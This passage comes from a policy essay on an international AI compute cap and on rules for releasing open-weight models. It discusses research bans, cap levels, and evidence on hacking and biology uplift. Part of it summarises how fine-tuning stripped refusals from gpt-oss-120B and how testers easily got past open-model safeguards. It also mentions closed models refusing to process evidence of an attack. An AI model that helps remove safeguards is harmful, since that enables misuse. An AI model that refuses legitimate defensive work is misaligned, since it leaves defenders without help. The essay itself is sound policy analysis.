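A cap works for decades only if methods improve slowly, so the MIRI draft also restricts research. If the ban slowed progress to 1.2× a year, effective compute at a fixed cap would take 25 years to grow 100-fold instead of four. Scher and colleagues concede that such restrictions are "normally a bad idea". They worry about sudden jumps as well as the steady annual gain. The transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress, and the next such discovery might come with little warning. A different approach to AI might also need far less compute from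 the start.

The research ban may well be the most burdensome part of the agreement for everyone. The cap binds only people who can afford a large training run, but the ban also applies to university groups and companies that will never come near the cap. MIRI explains that members would make it unlawful for their people to fund, host, teach or publish banned research anywhere in the world. Researchers in poor countries would have to give up work on efficiency, which could help people with few chips the most. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that costs $1 million to train today would cost about $110,000 in two years. Under a successful ban, it would still cost $1 million unless chips got cheaper.

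The ban would also reduce the compensation, because it would keep models under a fixed cap from becoming dangerous by limiting how much they could improve. The draft's exemption for research on single applications would limit this loss, but the boundary could be hard to draw if Epoch AI is right that most gains come from better data. The draft lists data curation among the methods behind frontier models, and a team building a model for a neglected language also spends much of its time selecting good text.

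Barnett expects governments to need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He thinks these limits are enforceable because few people can advance the leading models, so a government would struggle to recruit them in secret. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and limits on human researchers would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

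How broad the research ban has to be depends partly on whether progress needs large runs. If it does, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues, the cap itself would prevent some of it, and the coalition could perhaps restrict only the few lines of research that improve small runs. If progress comes mainly from data, a narrow ban would not cover it.

### Is 10^24 needlessly low?

The commenter who told MIRI that its cap is far below the thresholds in existing law also mentioned California's SB 53, which sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 FLOP. They supported MIRI's approach and suspected that legislators had chosen the existing numbers for political convenience, but warned that governments would consider it extreme to ban models that no regulator yet considers frontier, and would reject the ban.

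A better argument for a higher cap is that the MIRI draft lets people keep using open models from before the agreement that are larger than the cap allows. Forbidding new models of the same size therefore seems to give up benefits without removing any danger. Developing states would especially notice this, because a higher cap would improve what the coalition could offer them.

The weakness of this argument is that DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024, and a developer who spent the same 3×10^24 FLOP today would get a considerably stronger model, which outsiders could improve further. A higher cap also lets models trained under it reach any given level of ability sooner. Raising the cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP uses up as much margin as 2.1 years of progress at threefold improvement a year, 1.3 years at sixfold or ten months at 16-fold. Raising it to 10^27, as two other drafts propose, would use up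 three times as much.

These are short periods for an agreement that its authors expect might last decades. If research continues at its recent pace, a cap of 10^24 will soon allow the capabilities that a cap of 10^25 would allow now, so the lower cap will have delayed them by one or two years. If the research restrictions work, the difference in capability between the two caps could last as long as the agreement, and developing states would have a much stronger reason to argue for the higher one.

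## Where should the line for open release be drawn?

The compute cap is meant to prevent superintelligence, but a far weaker model could still help someone break into a hospital's computers or grow a dangerous virus. The MIRI draft doesn't regulate the release of finished models, so an agreement that promised open models would need a second line, at or below the cap, to determine which models developers may publish.

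### Hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison of open and closed models at hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. A data analyst could do some of the tasks, but the hardest eight usually take more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February.

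AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. Taking over one of these networks requires 32 steps, which the testers estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed Anthropic model almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

The simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders, so these results don't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-defended company. But the testers made no special effort to get the most out of the open models and think they slightly underestimated these models' abilities. Open models were also cheaper to run. One long attempt on a network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

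The lag between open and closed models could widen again. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two closed models from April 2026, which open models had not yet matched. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, which used flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading American models.

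Criminals already use open models. The security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Defenders use open models too. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to help contain the attack because the leading American closed models refused to process the evidence.

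The leading open models were probably trained with far more compute than the MIRI cap allows. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2×10^25 FLOP, twenty times the cap, according to the Epoch AI estimates in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). If training methods become three to six times more efficient each year, a model trained at the cap would match the models from those runs after 1.7 to 2.7 years. Today's open models therefore give a rough idea of what the coalition would be releasing in the second or third year of an agreement, unless its research restrictions slowed those improvements.

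### Biology

AISI finds that leading models now outperform PhD-level experts on written biology and chemistry questions, including some about why an experiment failed. These scores do not show whether a model can help a beginner do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience.

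Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues told them the goal of each task but not the method. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to a group that could use only the internet and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off.

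The models made no clear difference to the main result. Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). People with AI did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, but that gap could be due to chance. They also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

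Only nine people finished the core tasks, and a trial of this size would probably have missed a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13%. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or increased it substantially.

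Open models lagged closed ones by some months, so by early 2026 people could probably download models comparable to those in the trial. The trial is fair evidence that open models of that period gave beginners only modest help in the laboratory. It is much weaker evidence about later models, and it did not include trained biologists, who might make better use of the same advice.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests

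A developer who tests only the version it plans to publish will miss what attackers could do to the model afterwards. OpenAI tried to estimate the worst case before it released gpt-oss-120B in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker who had a computing budget of at least $1 million but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss-120B further in biology and hacking, using OpenAI's best methods.

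Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below "High" risk. In biology, a model reaches High when it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and below it on the other three. The non-profit SecureBio helped run four more tests. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 on these and three to five points better than DeepSeek-R1.

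The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking. The altered model could not complete any of OpenAI's five simulated networks without hints, and neither could o3. Ten months later, GLM-5.2 reached about the eleventh of 32 steps on AISI's network. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that a reassuring result can quickly go out of date.

OpenAI had an interest in finding its own model safe to publish. But Wallace and colleagues gave the rival open models no extra training, so they underestimated how dangerous those models already were, which made gpt-oss look worse by comparison. Their attacker also had enough computing power for roughly a full training run at the cap, far more computation than a small undeclared cluster could do in a few months.

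### Which safeguards survive release

AISI points out that publishing a model's weights permanently ends the developer's ability to monitor users, ban them or repair weaknesses. Any remaining protection has to come from the model itself, which may have been trained to refuse harmful requests or may lack the knowledge or skill to help with them.

Refusals offer little protection against a determined attacker. Wallace and colleagues reduced gpt-oss-120B's refusals of unsafe requests almost to zero while preserving its general ability. AISI's testers found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro barely hindered them. Refusals still have some value in a public service, where most users never try to get round them. For example, they could stop a clinic's chatbot from giving a patient dangerous instructions.

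Developers can also remove hazardous material from a model's training data. An attacker then has to find the missing knowledge and teach it to the model, which should be harder than removing refusals. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous biology and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not halved those datasets. The two did about equally well on biology tests.

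Halving the data evidently did not make gpt-oss much worse at biology, perhaps because the remaining half covered the same material. Removing a subject altogether might work better. Wallace and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which O'Brien and colleagues claim that filtering can build safeguards that resist tampering. Wallace and colleagues also warn that an attacker might gain something by adding the filtered documents back. Filtering is also limited in biology because much of the skill is general and a model with a web browser can look up facts missing from its training data.

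Chinese developers have begun weakening specific abilities of their models before release. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of Hy4 and that Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It is unclear how much of the reduction lasts once outsiders train the models further on security problems, which defenders have good reasons to do.

Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could eventually reach OpenAI's High level, and say that releasing them safely would probably require new methods to stop users from fine-tuning them for dangerous tasks. Until such methods work, the coalition should judge a model by what it can do without its safeguards.

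### A line set by compute

The European Union already uses compute to decide how much relief an open model gets. Its AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models four basic duties. A developer who publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from two of them, which are to write technical documentation and to give information to companies that build on the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

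This relief does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes such risk above 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can also designate models individually. ComplexDiscovery notes that the threshold is under review. Developers of these models may still publish the weights but must meet the full set of duties. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties against developers on 2 August 2026.

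The United States took the opposite approach in January 2025. A Commerce Department rule required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, starting at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, but exempted published weights of any size. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) explains that the rule also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to American controls, and that officials would normally refuse licences for destinations outside a short list of allies. A company could therefore publish such a model's weights worldwide without a licence, but needed one to send unpublished weights to a single customer in Brazil. Washington rescinded the rule in May 2025, so nobody learned how it would work in practice.

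The simplest compute line for open release under the bargain is the cap itself. Negotiators could also set the line lower, to leave room for outsiders' improvements. Either way, developers know before training whether they may publish. But compute is a poor guide to misuse, because the line would treat two models trained with the same compute alike even if one was much better at hacking.

### A line set by tested capability

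The coalition could instead test each finished model for dangerous abilities and allow release only if the model scores below a threshold. OpenAI did this voluntarily with gpt-oss-120B, and would presumably have had to reconsider releasing it if the altered version had reached High. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in July 2026 that all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo safety testing. According to ComplexDiscovery, he also called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

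The US government's 2026 framework selects models for review by tested ability but excludes open models. In early June, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary programme that gives the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. On 4 August, officials told the leading companies how they would choose the models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking ability in benchmark tests. Open models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply.

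The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* adds that the exemption includes Chinese models. An industry adviser quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", since it depends on developers' cooperation. This objection would be much weaker under a treaty that China had also signed.

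Testing a model measures its danger more directly than compute does, but tests can miss a dangerous ability. If one in 20 models submitted for release were dangerous and tests caught nine out of ten of them, each submission would have a 0.5% chance of putting a dangerous model into circulation. With four submissions a year for ten years, the chance of at least one dangerous model getting through would be about 18%. Better tests or fewer releases would reduce this risk.

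Testers also have to decide how many attempts to allow a model at each task. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each task to solve 75% of professional-level hacking exercises. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not. The same model might therefore pass or fail depending on which kind of attacker the testers assume.

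### A peg to what is already available

A developer can also ask what a release adds to the tools people already have. ComplexDiscovery attributes the idea of marginal risk to a 2023 brief led by Rishi Bommasani at Stanford University. The brief recommended that governments judge an open model by the danger it adds beyond that of closed models and older technology such as web search. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120B against the High threshold and also asked what its release would add. It found that on most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120B's level.

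A peg turns this comparison into a rule, under which developers may publish anything no more dangerous than the best open model. The 2025 American export rule had a version of this for closed models. As Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains, a closed model needed no licence if it was trained with less compute than the largest published model. For example, the control on an American company's closed model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP would have lapsed as soon as anyone in the world published a model trained with 3×10^26.

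A peg can rise with each release. Test scores are noisy, so a workable peg has to tolerate small differences. The altered gpt-oss beat DeepSeek-R1 by three to five points on SecureBio's tests, and OpenAI considered the added risk small. But the new release then becomes the standard for the next one. Five releases that each improve on the last by four points would raise the open frontier by 20. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers also consider a model's absolute risk.

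Competition would speed this up. If American developers could match the best Chinese open model and Chinese developers could match the best American one, each country's latest release would justify the other's next, and neither government would have to decide that the higher level was acceptable.

A treaty changes the baseline for judging the risk of an open release. Without one, a cautious developer reduces risk only slightly by holding back a model if a rival will soon publish an equivalent. Suppose the rival would take four months and the model adds one unit of risk a month. Releasing it early then adds four units. But if every developer able to make an equivalent belongs to a coalition that would otherwise forbid its release, nobody else will publish one, and the same release adds 120 units over ten years. The argument that someone else would have released the model is therefore fair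 in an open market but much weaker for a coalition that controls who may release what.

In the treaty's first years, most new models trained under the cap would be weaker than the best open models already in use. Their marginal risk would be close to zero by the usual comparison with available models, which is a good reason to allow early releases. The risk would grow once new models caught up.

A new model that is no more capable than an old one can still add risk if it is easier to run. Kimi K3 needs more memory than 16 H100s have, but a later model with the same hacking skill might fit on a laptop, where many more people could use it and hide what they were doing. A peg should therefore compare models on the cost of an attack as well as on test scores.

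Negotiators could freeze the baseline so that it doesn't rise with each new release. They would list the best open models on the day the agreement is signed, test them in their most dangerous form, and compare every later model with them. But like a falling cap, a frozen baseline would give recipients cheaper models, not better ones, at least in areas where the tests can't separate useful skills from dangerous ones.

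### What governments had decided by December 2026

China published the most detailed proposal in October 2026, and it combines all three kinds of line. The commerce and science ministries proposed adding AI to the list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only under licence. Different treatment would apply to different models:

- Tools able to attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets would face an export ban.
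- The core technology of the most advanced models, including their weights, would need a licence. A model qualifies at 10^26 FLOP, at two trillion weights, or by ranking in the world's top ten.
- Exports of open-source technology could get simpler treatment, such as an automatic licence.
- Technology that is already public would be outside the rules.

The compute threshold would initially cover no models, because the largest Chinese training runs used a fifth of that amount. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, above the limit of two trillion weights. The top-ten rule could cover many more, because it applies to rankings for overall performance, particular skills, number of users, safety and training efficiency, and the draft does not specify whose rankings count.

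Under the top-ten rule, a Chinese model drops out of the ranking as other countries' models improve and no longer needs a licence, even though it is as capable as before. A compute cap that slowed everyone down would create the opposite problem, because ten models would always be in the top ten, however harmless, and they would probably include the ones recipients most wanted.

The rules' effect on open releases is still unclear. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* mentions the automatic licence, which would make release easy. But companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies while the ministries work on the final text, and the registration form may be aimed partly at open releases, according to ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk also argues that companies have an incentive to publish quickly, because the rules would not cover models that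 are already public. Alibaba, however, released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, according to Ding and Anderson.

Public consultation on the Chinese draft closed on 15 November, and news reports that month still called the export ban a proposal. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, warned that Indian businesses could not be sure of future releases. These businesses could still use many Chinese models through hosted services, which the ministry said would mostly stay outside the controls. Hosted access is less useful than open weights to a government that wants independence from foreign suppliers.

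The US government had not adopted a line for open models. Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) reported in mid-July that officials might still act on concerns about China. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cited a New York Times report that the White House preferred bans on particular Chinese models. When officials presented the testing framework in August, they told companies they were considering extending it to open models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026).

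By 24 November the official US position was "strong support" for open models, according to a statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, although Washington was still considering tougher action against Chinese models. On 3 December, officials met the six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. They agreed on an outside auditor for each company by the end of the year and aimed for a board review by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports these dates but no commitment on open weights.

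Of the three governments, only the EU therefore had a compute threshold in force that affected open models, and developers whose models cross it take on paperwork and safety duties. None of the three had a rule establishing which open models a developing country could count on.

### Testing the rules against the bargain

A state that accepts a cap in return for open models needs to know roughly what it will get and how to check that the coalition is applying the rule honestly. The coalition needs a rule that does limited damage if it turns out to be wrong.

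| Rule | Can recipients predict it? | Can recipients check it? | Is it safe if wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | Yes, unless the parties move the line | Only through inspectors' records | No, because it ignores what the model can do |
| Tested capability | No, since results arrive after training | Partly, by repeating the tests on the published model | More than the others, if the threshold leaves a margin |
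| Moving peg | Poorly, because it depends on others' releases | Yes, by comparing two models they can download | No, because each mistake raises the next limit |
| Frozen peg | Yes | Yes | Only if the listed models are safe themselves |

A compute line would be the easiest rule for recipients to predict, but the hardest for the coalition to defend after an accident. A line based on tested capability would be easier to defend but harder to predict, because a company might announce a model for March, fail the test in February and deliver nothing. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* similarly argues that developers can't plan around American open releases because they are voluntary and irregular. It proposes giving laboratories legal permission to cooperate on security threats. In return, they would publish capable open models on a predictable schedule after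 independent risk evaluations.

A treaty could copy the schedule. The coalition would promise a release every year, for instance, and train each model with enough safety margin that it would rarely fail. If one did fail, developers would have a fixed period to weaken the dangerous ability and resubmit the model, and the coalition would pay recipients for the delay. These payments would give the coalition less reason to fail models for political purposes.

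Checking the tests is harder. Trump's order directs agencies to build a classified process for choosing which models to review, so outsiders would not see how officials decided. Keeping some test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train for them and some biology questions are dangerous to publish. But a secret test also lets Washington or Beijing block a model for commercial reasons and call it a security decision. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, complained in August that the United States lacks a "statutory, predictable process" for evaluating the security of frontier models, according to TechCentral.ie. Recipient states would have the same complaint and less influence over the process.

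It would help if experts from recipient states sat on the testing panel and saw the questions under the same secrecy rules as the Americans and Chinese. Recipients could also rerun the less sensitive tests on every published model. This is affordable, since ten long hacking runs with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460 at AISI's prices. But they could not rerun tests on the models the panel had rejected, and they would be most suspicious about those, so they would need the seats on the panel more than the right to rerun tests.

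The rules could also be combined. Inspectors would already know how much compute was used to train each model, so the coalition could exempt small models from full testing, perhaps those trained with less than 10^22 FLOP, and lower that threshold as methods improved. For models between the threshold and the cap, the panel's experts would train each model further and then test it, with a generous budget for repeated attempts. In borderline cases, the panel could compare the new model with a fixed list of older open models. If it did no better on dangerous tasks and cost about as much to run, blocking it would not make anyone safer.

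When a model was clearly stronger than those on the list and close to the danger threshold, the panel would have to weigh the real benefit of publishing its weights against a harm it could not undo. The owner could instead host the model for members while defenders repaired the flaws it found, and the panel could reconsider publishing the weights a year later. Recipients would give up some independence, but only for the releases where a mistake would do the most harm.
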